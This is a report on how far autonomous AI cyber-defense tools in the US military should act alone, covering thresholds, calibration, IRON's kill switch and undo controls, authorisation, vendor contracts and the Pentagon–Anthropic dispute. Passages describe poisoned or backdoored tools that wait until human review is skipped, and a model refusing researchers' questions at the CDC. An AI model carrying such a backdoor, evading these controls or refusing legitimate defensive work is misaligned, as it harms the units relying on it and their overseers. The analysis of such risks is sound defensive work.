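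The loss from waiting is small when an analyst can respond in two minutes and much larger at 3 a.m. if nobody is on duty, so the same action could reasonably need approval by day and run alone at night. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber advisor, has suggested that the Army may need a different threshold in wartime, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*. If a wave of attacks raised the server's *L* from 100 to 1,000, the threshold would fall to 33%. But a mistake may also do more harm in war, as in Stanton's example of the infantryman who loses his radio. If *C* rose tenfold as well, the threshold would still be 83%. War therefore justifies more autonomy only for actions where the loss from waiting grows proportionally more than the harm from a mistake.

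The rule applies to one action at a time, which can be misleading when a tool repeats an error. Isolating one laptop may interrupt work for an hour, but isolating all 200 laptops in a headquarters could stop its work entirely. The administrator should therefore limit how many actions a tool may take in an hour before it needs approval, even if each action passes the threshold.

### Confidence scores and track records

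A tool can apply the rule only if its confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the cases it scores at 0.90 are real threats. Many scores are not. Suppose a vendor calibrated a detector on data in which half the files were malicious. On those data, a score of 0.90 meant odds of nine to one that a file was malicious. In the Navy's cost model, only 1.16% of files were malicious. If malicious and harmless files otherwise look the same as before, the odds on that network are

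$$9\times\frac{0.0116}{0.9884}\approx 0.106,$$

which is a probability of about 10%. A tool that took its own score literally would isolate the critical server, since 90% is above the 83% threshold. The expected cost of acting would be about 450 hours, compared with 10 for waiting. The laptop's threshold is so low that isolating it would still be the right decision.

To check calibration, an administrator can group past alerts by score and compare each group's average score with the share that proved real. Of 100 alerts with scores near 0.90, about 90 should prove to be real threats, give or take six. The administrator needs to repeat the check as the network and the attacks change. With an agent built on a language model, the score may be only text the model has written, so the administrator should be even more reluctant to use it before checking it against outcomes.

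A record of correct actions is also evidence, but it takes a long time to build. By the same rule of thumb as for false alarms, the administrator needs about 3,000 independent actions without an error to be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below one in 1,000. If the tool makes one error, the administrator needs about 4,700 actions in total.

Axios reports that Army Cyber Command may pilot new AI tools in cycles of 30 to 90 days. Collecting 3,000 actions in 90 days would require about 33 a day. Administrators can collect them at little risk by having the tool propose actions without carrying them out, as long as someone checks whether each proposal was right. However, isolating 3,000 computers during one incident would not count as 3,000 independent actions, because the tool may have made the same judgement each time. Results for one kind of action are also weak evidence about another,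 so thousands of correct laptop isolations reveal little about whether the tool would isolate servers correctly.

### Project Griffin

The Army is now trying to buy a system that would act on such scores, called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). Project Griffin grew out of the April exercise, after which Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and chose three, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. The Army published the solicitation in August 2026 and gave companies until 27 August to reply.

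IRON is to take in security alerts from many sources, separate real threats from false positives, and respond automatically when conditions meet set thresholds. The solicitation, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin*, gives isolating computers and blocking malicious traffic as examples of such responses. IRON would respond through policy enforcement points, the parts of a network that permit or cut off access. In an example from NSA's *Automation and Orchestration Pillar*, such a point ends a user's connection after another component detects an unusual pattern of access. Griffin's enforcement points would include existing products such as Microsoft Defender.

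DefenseScoop reports that the Army wants four controls:

- **Adjustable confidence thresholds.** Administrators can set, change and audit the confidence required for each level of response.
- **An audit trail.** IRON creates or updates a service ticket for every action.
- **A master kill switch.** It stops pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds.
- **An undo function.** It reverses commands that the agents have sent to the enforcement points.

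These controls would give an administrator much of what Norton asked for in 2019, but each has limits. Adjustable thresholds let a unit treat laptops and servers differently, but they are useful only if the scores are calibrated, and neither published description lists calibration as a requirement. A ticket for every action would not record the threats that IRON detected but did not act on. The kill switch applies only to pending actions, so an administrator would need the undo function to restore a server that IRON has already isolated.

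Some actions will also be easier to undo than others. IRON's commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities. A temporary block expires by itself, whereas removing a patch brings back the weakness it fixed and may not repair whatever the patch broke. The two actions should therefore have different thresholds.

The solicitation was open for a week and drew 108 submissions, according to The Vanguard USA, which cites the magazine National Defense. The Army narrowed these to ten companies and then two. In late October it announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total, MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* reports. The Army's new project office for cyber warfare will run the pilot, according to ExecutiveGov. Eubank said a unit of his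 command called Task Force Secure will operate the resulting system.

Officials have left open how much IRON will do alone. In August, Pugh described agents that would respond with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously", and acknowledged unresolved policy and legal questions. According to MeriTalk, he said in October the first awards covered the "take action" part of the project, with responses kept within limits that an operator sets. The Army does not appear to have published any results from the pilot, so outsiders cannot yet tell how often the system acts wrongly.

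The Army claims a success rate of about 90% for Panoptic Junction. That figure would help to estimate *p* only if it is the system's precision. If it is, acting on the system's alerts automatically would easily pass the laptop's threshold and narrowly pass the server's.

### Army Cyber Command's supervised agents

The agents that Army Cyber Command builds itself have less freedom than the solicitation proposes for IRON. By August, 17 of the command's teams were using agents to search the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Eubank said that people remained responsible for every decision about risk.

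Each agent trains for one job in the cyber force, such as host analyst or data engineer. It starts in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs* reports that an agent needs the command's Job Qualification Readiness approval before it receives a mission. People then supervise its work on the Army's network, and a governance board decides which tasks it may do unsupervised. Eubank wants to loosen the restrictions gradually.

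In *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, Lawrence (2026) quotes Eubank as saying in October that no agent had "strayed to this point". This is encouraging, but he didn't say how many actions the agents had taken or what counted as straying. Even after 100 independent actions without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. The agents have also worked under tight restrictions, so their record is weaker evidence of how they would behave with fewer.

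The command treats each agent like a newly trained human operator. This is a sensible way to assign permissions, because a newcomer starts with few and earns more, but it works less well for judging reliability. When an agent makes a mistake, staff correct it and it gets more training, which may change how it handles tasks it used to do well. The command should therefore repeat the qualification tests and restart the count of error-free actions after each round of training. Agents built on the same model may also all make the same mistake, which 17 people trained separately probably would not.

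Eubank says the command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. If it runs its models on its own hardware, it can also keep a qualified version in service as long as it wants.

### Approving rules instead of actions

DISA's Brian Hermann described a different path in 2026. In the first stage, AI tools write response rules and people review each one before it takes effect. In the second, once operators are comfortable with the results, some rules would take effect "right out of the gate", according to MeriTalk. Hermann does not expect these rules to be perfect, and he says the department still has to learn how to reach the second stage.

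Reviewing rules instead of individual actions could relieve the shortage of reviewers, because one review covers every action the rule later triggers. Suppose a tool proposes to block any computer that sends more than 500 megabytes at night to an unfamiliar server. An analyst can run the rule on last month's traffic, find that it would have blocked three legitimate backups, and add an exception. That might take an hour, but it could replace hundreds of rushed approvals. However, a bad rule can also do damage hundreds of times, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. As an intermediate step, a new rule could take effect immediately on a few computers and expire after an hour unless somebody approves it.

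The poisoning that worries Hermann could also corrupt the rules a tool proposes. DISA is combining its security and operational data in one environment, which Hermann expected to be complete by the end of 2026. An intruder who could alter the shared data might influence several tools at once.

Readable rules offer some protection, since a reviewer can see whether a proposed rule exempts an unfamiliar address. Review is therefore most valuable against poisoning, but Hermann hopes eventually to skip it for some rules. An attacker who has planted a backdoor has good reason to leave it unused until review is skipped. A tool could complete 3,000 supervised actions without an error, and the attacker could still trigger the backdoor on the next one.

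For this reason, some restrictions should stay in place no matter how good the tool's record is, and the tool should not be able to change them. If the firewall itself rejects any rule that would cut off the unit's radios, a poisoned tool cannot cut them off through that firewall, no matter how high its confidence score is.

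## Official requirements, authorisation and contract rights

A firewall that rejects commands to cut off a unit's radios works without the vendor's cooperation. Most other safeguards need the vendor's help, including an old version to return to and logs that record scores. Policy can direct the military to ask for these, and an official can refuse to approve a tool without them, but the vendor has to provide them only if a contract requires it.

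### The 2020 principles and the 2026 strategy

In February 2020, a year after Norton's speech, the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle covers much of her first demand. Relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of a system and how its makers developed it, with methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. The "governable" principle covers her second demand and part of the third. Staff should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

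"Appropriate" is as open to interpretation as Norton's wording. "Governable" also goes no further than deactivation, so an off switch might satisfy it even if the administrator could not roll the tool back, undo its actions or restart it.

NATO adopted six principles in 2021, and its text on governability closely follows the American one. The UK Ministry of Defence published five principles in 2022. In November 2024 it turned them into instructions in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI.

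| Norton's demand | US principles | NATO principles | UK principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show what goes into the tool | Auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Understandable and transparent applications, open to review | Relevant people understand the system and its outputs |
| Recognise when it goes wrong | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Ability to detect unintended consequences | Demonstrable reliability, robustness and security |
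| Back it out | Ability to disengage or deactivate it | Ability to disengage or deactivate it | Clearly defined means of human control throughout its life |

None of the three sets of principles mentions restarting a tool. JSP 936 is probably the most useful to an administrator because it assigns duties to particular roles, including a senior officer in each defence organisation who is accountable for responsible AI. NATO leaves its members to apply its principles. General principles are often hard to apply, and *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes a large gap between recommendations on AI and what organisations do.

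It is unclear how much weight the American principles still carry. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy for the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, on 9 January 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes a section of the strategy headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", in which Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The court's account mentions no repeal of the 2020 principles, and the department's Tailoring Guide had relied on them six months before the new strategy. They may well remain in force, but an administrator would be unwise to count on them in a dispute with a vendor.

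The new provision stops a vendor from restricting what the military may lawfully do with a tool. It does not oblige the vendor to explain the tool, give notice of changes or keep old versions, so a vendor could accept the provision and still refuse everything Norton asked for.

### Who approves a tool, and on what evidence

Every system on a military network needs an authorisation to operate. Suppose a unit wants to install a vendor's endpoint detector. The system's owner first estimates how much harm would follow if the system leaked information, corrupted it or stopped working, and chooses security controls to match. Staff implement and test the controls, and an assessor reviews the results. The authorising official for that part of the department then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

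Under DoD's Tailoring Guide, the computers and software that host a model need an authorisation, but the model itself does not. Staff assess the model separately and add the results to the host system's file. The file should include a software bill of materials and show the authorising official where the model came from, how its makers trained it, what security scans found and how it performed in tests.

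The guide also recommends steps for each stage of a tool's life. Before a purchase, cybersecurity staff should help write the requirements and put security standards into the contract. They should obtain documents showing where the data came from, and review the supplier again whenever it releases new functions. During development, the team should train models only in an approved environment and check that nobody has tampered with them. To make rollback easier, it can also package the models in containers, which bundle a program with what it needs to run. The buyer of a finished commercial product can take few of these development steps and has to ask for evidence that the vendor took them.

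Before the tool enters service, its owner needs a written agreement covering how the tool interacts with any system outside its boundary. One purpose is to prevent defenders from mistaking the tool for an attacker, which could easily happen with an agent that searches logs and changes firewalls. Once the tool is running, staff should review the security controls at least once a year and scan for weaknesses whenever they add a model. When they retire it, they have to dispose of the weights, data and test results securely, so a unit that wants to compare a successor with the old tool should arrange to keep the test results.

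Much of this is advice. Parts of the department may meet the underlying rules in their own way, and the guide does not apply retroactively to tools already in use.

An authorisation also doesn't mean a tool works well. The guide states that authorising officials are not responsible for a model's performance, although performance figures should inform their decisions. An official could properly approve a detector that misses every malicious PDF if its host was secure and the official knew about the gap and accepted it.

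Adding a new model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation unless the authorising official decides that the risk has changed. This lets vendors improve their tools quickly, but it also means that an official may sign once for a tool that then changes thousands of times. At CrowdStrike's pace of 10 to 12 rule updates a day, a three-year authorisation would cover about 11,000 to 13,000 updates. To address this, the official could set conditions at the start, such as a known-answer test after every new model and a limit on how far recall may fall.

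The department can already authorise systems conditionally. Under the guide, an official who approves a system without adequate evidence must limit the authorisation and record the gaps in a plan for fixing them. A sensible limit for a poorly documented detector would be to let it raise alerts but not act on them.

The department also wants to extend continuous authorisation to AI, so that a system keeps its approval through constant monitoring. This suits tools that change often, but in July 2025 officials were still working out the criteria. Ordinary security monitoring would reveal an unpatched server but not a detector that has begun to miss attacks.

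Another unit can reuse the evidence from an earlier authorisation instead of repeating the tests, but it first has to check that the evidence fits the new use. Results from an office with a fast connection would be weak evidence of how the same detector performs on a ship that is often offline.

### An assurance case for withdrawing an update

A file full of test reports can be hard for an official to judge. An assurance case organises the reports as evidence for each step of an argument that supports a stated claim. Engineers have used such cases for decades to argue that aircraft and railways are safe.

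If a vendor claims that the unit can withdraw a faulty update within an hour, the claim first needs a precise meaning. The hour could start when the vendor releases the update, when the first computer fails or when somebody decides to act. "Withdraw" could mean that the vendor stops sending the update or that no computer is still running it. In July 2024, CrowdStrike stopped sending a faulty update after 78 minutes, but removing it from every computer took days.

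The unit might settle on this wording: "Within 60 minutes of the first failure, every connected computer is running the previous version." The argument is that noticing the fault takes at most 20 minutes, ordering the withdrawal 10 and switching the computers back 25, for a total of at most 55.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice the fault within 20 minutes | Unannounced drills on test computers | The fault causes missed attacks but no crashes |
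| Someone on duty orders the withdrawal within 10 minutes | Written authority, duty rosters, a drill at 3 a.m. | Only one officer may give the order |
| The unit holds a sound earlier version and may use it | A matching hash, known-answer results, the licence | The licence covers only the newest version |
| Computers switch back within 25 minutes | Timed trials on every type of computer, including some that cannot start | Technicians must enter recovery keys by hand |

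The last column is the most useful to the official. The first row shows that the claim cannot hold for every kind of faulty update, because staff might take weeks to notice a fall in recall. An honest case would therefore be limited to the claim that the unit can withdraw an update that crashes computers or sends analysts far too many alerts. If nobody has tried the procedure on computers that cannot start, the official can approve the tool on condition that the unit does so within a month and, until then, updates only a few computers at a time.

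The evidence has to be fairly strong. If the four supporting claims are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. Twenty successful drills in a row would not rule out a failure rate as high as 14%. The unit would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the procedure works at least nine times in ten.

A serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A vendor that writes the case for its own tool also has an incentive to win approval. The official could ask a separate team to look for reasons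 the claim is false, and should be suspicious if the team finds none.

### What a contract has to add

Norton could give binding directions to every service and agency on the network, but not to a vendor, which owes the military only what the law and its contracts require.

A contract for commercial software may entitle the Pentagon to very little technical information. The department's purchasing rules have long required it to buy such software under the licence the vendor normally offers the public, with only the rights in that licence. It also cannot require a vendor to hand over technical information that the public doesn't usually get, except about changes made at the government's expense. Norton's first demand therefore conflicts with the department's own rules unless the vendor agrees to provide more. The department usually gets broader rights in software it has paid to develop, but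 vendors develop most detectors with their own money.

The following clauses would secure the main things an administrator needs.

| Clause | What the vendor would agree to | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe training data, known failures and outside services, and keep the description current | It reveals weaknesses | Restrict who may read it |
| Testing rights | Let the unit test with its own files and share named results with other units | The unit may configure the tool badly | Let the vendor comment before the unit shares results |
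| Notice of changes | Supply a hash and a description of each new model, and let the unit delay it | Delay leaves computers exposed | The unit accepts the risk of delays it chooses |
| Logs | Record the version, score and threshold behind each verdict in a format other software can read | Scores help attackers, and storage is expensive | Restrict access, and agree on what to sample |
| Old versions | Let the unit store and run earlier versions for a year | Old versions have known flaws | Exclude versions with serious flaws |
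| Exit | Keep the service running for an agreed period, export logs and rules, and delete the unit's data | Support costs money after the contract ends | Agree on a price in advance |

The right to share named results is particularly important because, if every unit signs a licence that keeps results anonymous, as Oak Ridge did, each may have to discover the same fault for itself.

Vendors can realistically give advance notice of new models, which they release fairly infrequently, but no administrator could read a dozen notices a day about detection rules. Vendors could instead send a machine-readable record with each rule update, so that the unit's own software can delay the update and link it to any later change in the tool's behaviour.

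The clauses also have to bind the vendor's suppliers. A vendor that sells an agent but rents the underlying language model from another company may be unable to keep a promise to preserve old versions. The buyer should ask whether the model's maker has agreed to the same terms, and who will pay if that company retires it early.

A contract right is of little use if the unit cannot enforce it. An administrator who suspects an unannounced change needs a hash or the statistical tests described earlier to prove it. The contract could then reduce the vendor's payment, but that would not repair the network during an attack. Keeping a copy of the old version on the unit's own server is therefore safer than relying on the vendor's promise to supply one later. DISA has more bargaining power than a single unit, so it makes sense for DISA to negotiate these terms once for the whole network, though some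 vendors would still refuse them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute in 2026 led two courts to consider how much control a company keeps over a model after supplying it to the military. Since March 2025 the department had used other companies' platforms to run Claude Gov, a version of the language model Claude, made by the US company Anthropic. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either.

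On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He made the designation in early March under two laws.

Under Secretary Emil Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, that the model might degrade as the company introduced new data, and that a "black box controlled by a hostile party" could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He later said in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for an exception to their limits. In April, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote that operational control should "belong to the Commander-in-Chief and Department of War, not a tech company", according to MeriTalk.

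Anthropic replied that once it hands the model over, it cannot access, alter or shut down the model. It also cannot see the department's prompts. A deployed model does not change by itself, and updating it means replacing it with a newly trained one. Cloud companies and the department test each new model before the department approves it for use. The limits on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

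The government did not rebut this evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. It argued instead that it could not trust the company to protect the model's integrity.

On 27 August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic. The judge saw no sign that officials really feared sabotage, since the department had kept negotiating a contract after the designation.

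On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may interfere with a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority decided the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access afterwards. The majority also found that Anthropic was designated because it refused a contract term, and that the designation was unrelated to its public advocacy.

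The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority thought it reasonable for the department to fear that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. They had to decide only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

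### Who can change a model or switch it off

The two rulings concern different kinds of control, so they conflict less than their results suggest. The table compares the arrangement Anthropic described with two others.

| Power | Model on its maker's servers | Claude Gov | Open-weight model on the unit's hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the model in use | Its maker | The department, by approving a replacement | The unit |
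| Switch it off | Its maker | The department, and presumably the company that hosts it | The unit |
| Decide what it refuses to do | Its maker | Anthropic, through training | Its maker, unless the unit retrains it |
| Withhold the next version | Its maker | Anthropic | Its maker |

Michael's memo described risks that are realistic for a model that runs on its maker's own servers, but the evidence in court was that Claude Gov did not work that way. An administrator should ask where a model runs and who can replace it, because the answers may differ between two products built on the same model.

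The appeals court also counted it against Anthropic that the company could in theory push updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). This point seems weak if the department tests each new model and can decline it. The majority's concern about training is stronger. A model trained to refuse certain requests can refuse one during an attack without any signal from its maker, and a defender might plausibly ask for something that looks dangerous, such as an explanation of how a piece of malware works.

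In the refusal incident the government cited, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A unit could test for refusals fairly easily by giving an agent 300 realistic security tasks and counting how many it refuses. Even if it refuses none, the true rate could be as high as 1%, so an agent handling 1,000 tasks a day might still refuse ten of them.

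Government lawyers argued that such testing has narrow limits. They told the California court that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). One of the appeal judges, Neomi Rao, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The backdoor results of Goldwasser and colleagues partly support the government's argument, since no feasible number of queries can rule out a well-made backdoor.

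That problem applies to every vendor, so it gives the department no reason to prefer one of Anthropic's competitors. The department can fairly answer that when tests can establish so little, it has to rely more on its trust in the company, but it then needs evidence about the company. A company's open refusal of a contract term is good evidence that it may disagree with its customer about what the product should do, but it does little to show that the company would secretly sabotage the product.

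The ruling might also affect what vendors disclose. Anthropic had presented its limits partly as a warning about how its models fail, and Norton wanted vendors to be candid about such failures. The appeals court's reading of the law could apply to other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Some vendors may decide it is safer to say less about what their tools should not do. On the majority's account, however, a vendor that described the same weaknesses but accepted the department's terms would not have risked designation.

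The California court's permanent injunction blocks the first designation, but the second remains in force and allows the department to exclude Anthropic from its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

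The most practical lesson for administrators is that a unit needs a plan for losing a tool through its own government's decision as well as the vendor's. The department authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work in June 2025. Nine months later, its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, although the vendor had not switched anything off.

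### Several vendors and open-weight models

Buyers can prepare by using more than one vendor. At a meeting in February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors to choose from. A second vendor also gives the buyer more bargaining power over contract terms.

The benefit of a second vendor depends on how independent the two vendors are. If each has a 5% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year and the causes are unrelated, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. But if both run on the same cloud service, and that service has a 2% chance of a serious failure, the chance of losing both is at least 2%. Two agents may also rely on the same language model under different names, which a bill of materials should reveal.

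A second vendor adds licence fees, another product for staff to learn, and more software that an attacker could exploit. If the unit leaves the second tool unused, nobody will know how well it works on the unit's network. Running it in alert-only mode would build a record of its performance and keep its settings current. If the tool is an agent, the unit would also need to rewrite and retest the agent's standing instructions.

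Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give administrators more control. Once a unit has a copy on its own hardware, no company can alter it remotely or take it away. The administrator can check the model's hash, query it without limit, examine its output probabilities and keep the same version as long as necessary. The unit therefore gets several of the contract rights above without negotiating for them.

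It doesn't meet the first demand, because the unit cannot tell from the weights alone what data the maker used or whether somebody tampered with them. The maker may be based in a rival country. The appeals court's concern about training also applies. The unit could retrain the model to remove unwanted refusals, but this risks making it worse at something else. Attackers can also download the same weights and practise against them in private.

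The unit also takes over work that a vendor would otherwise do. It needs suitable hardware and people who can maintain the model, find its faults and replace it when attackers' methods change. It may also have no outside support if something goes wrong at night. For a small unit this could easily be worse than depending on a vendor, so a central organisation such as DISA would be better placed to maintain one model for many units.

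A reasonable compromise is for the unit to use a vendor's more capable model for daily work and keep an open-weight model as a backup for the few essential tasks, such as sorting urgent alerts. The unit should get the backup's host system authorised in advance, because otherwise it would not have permission to run the backup if it lost the vendor's model during an attack.
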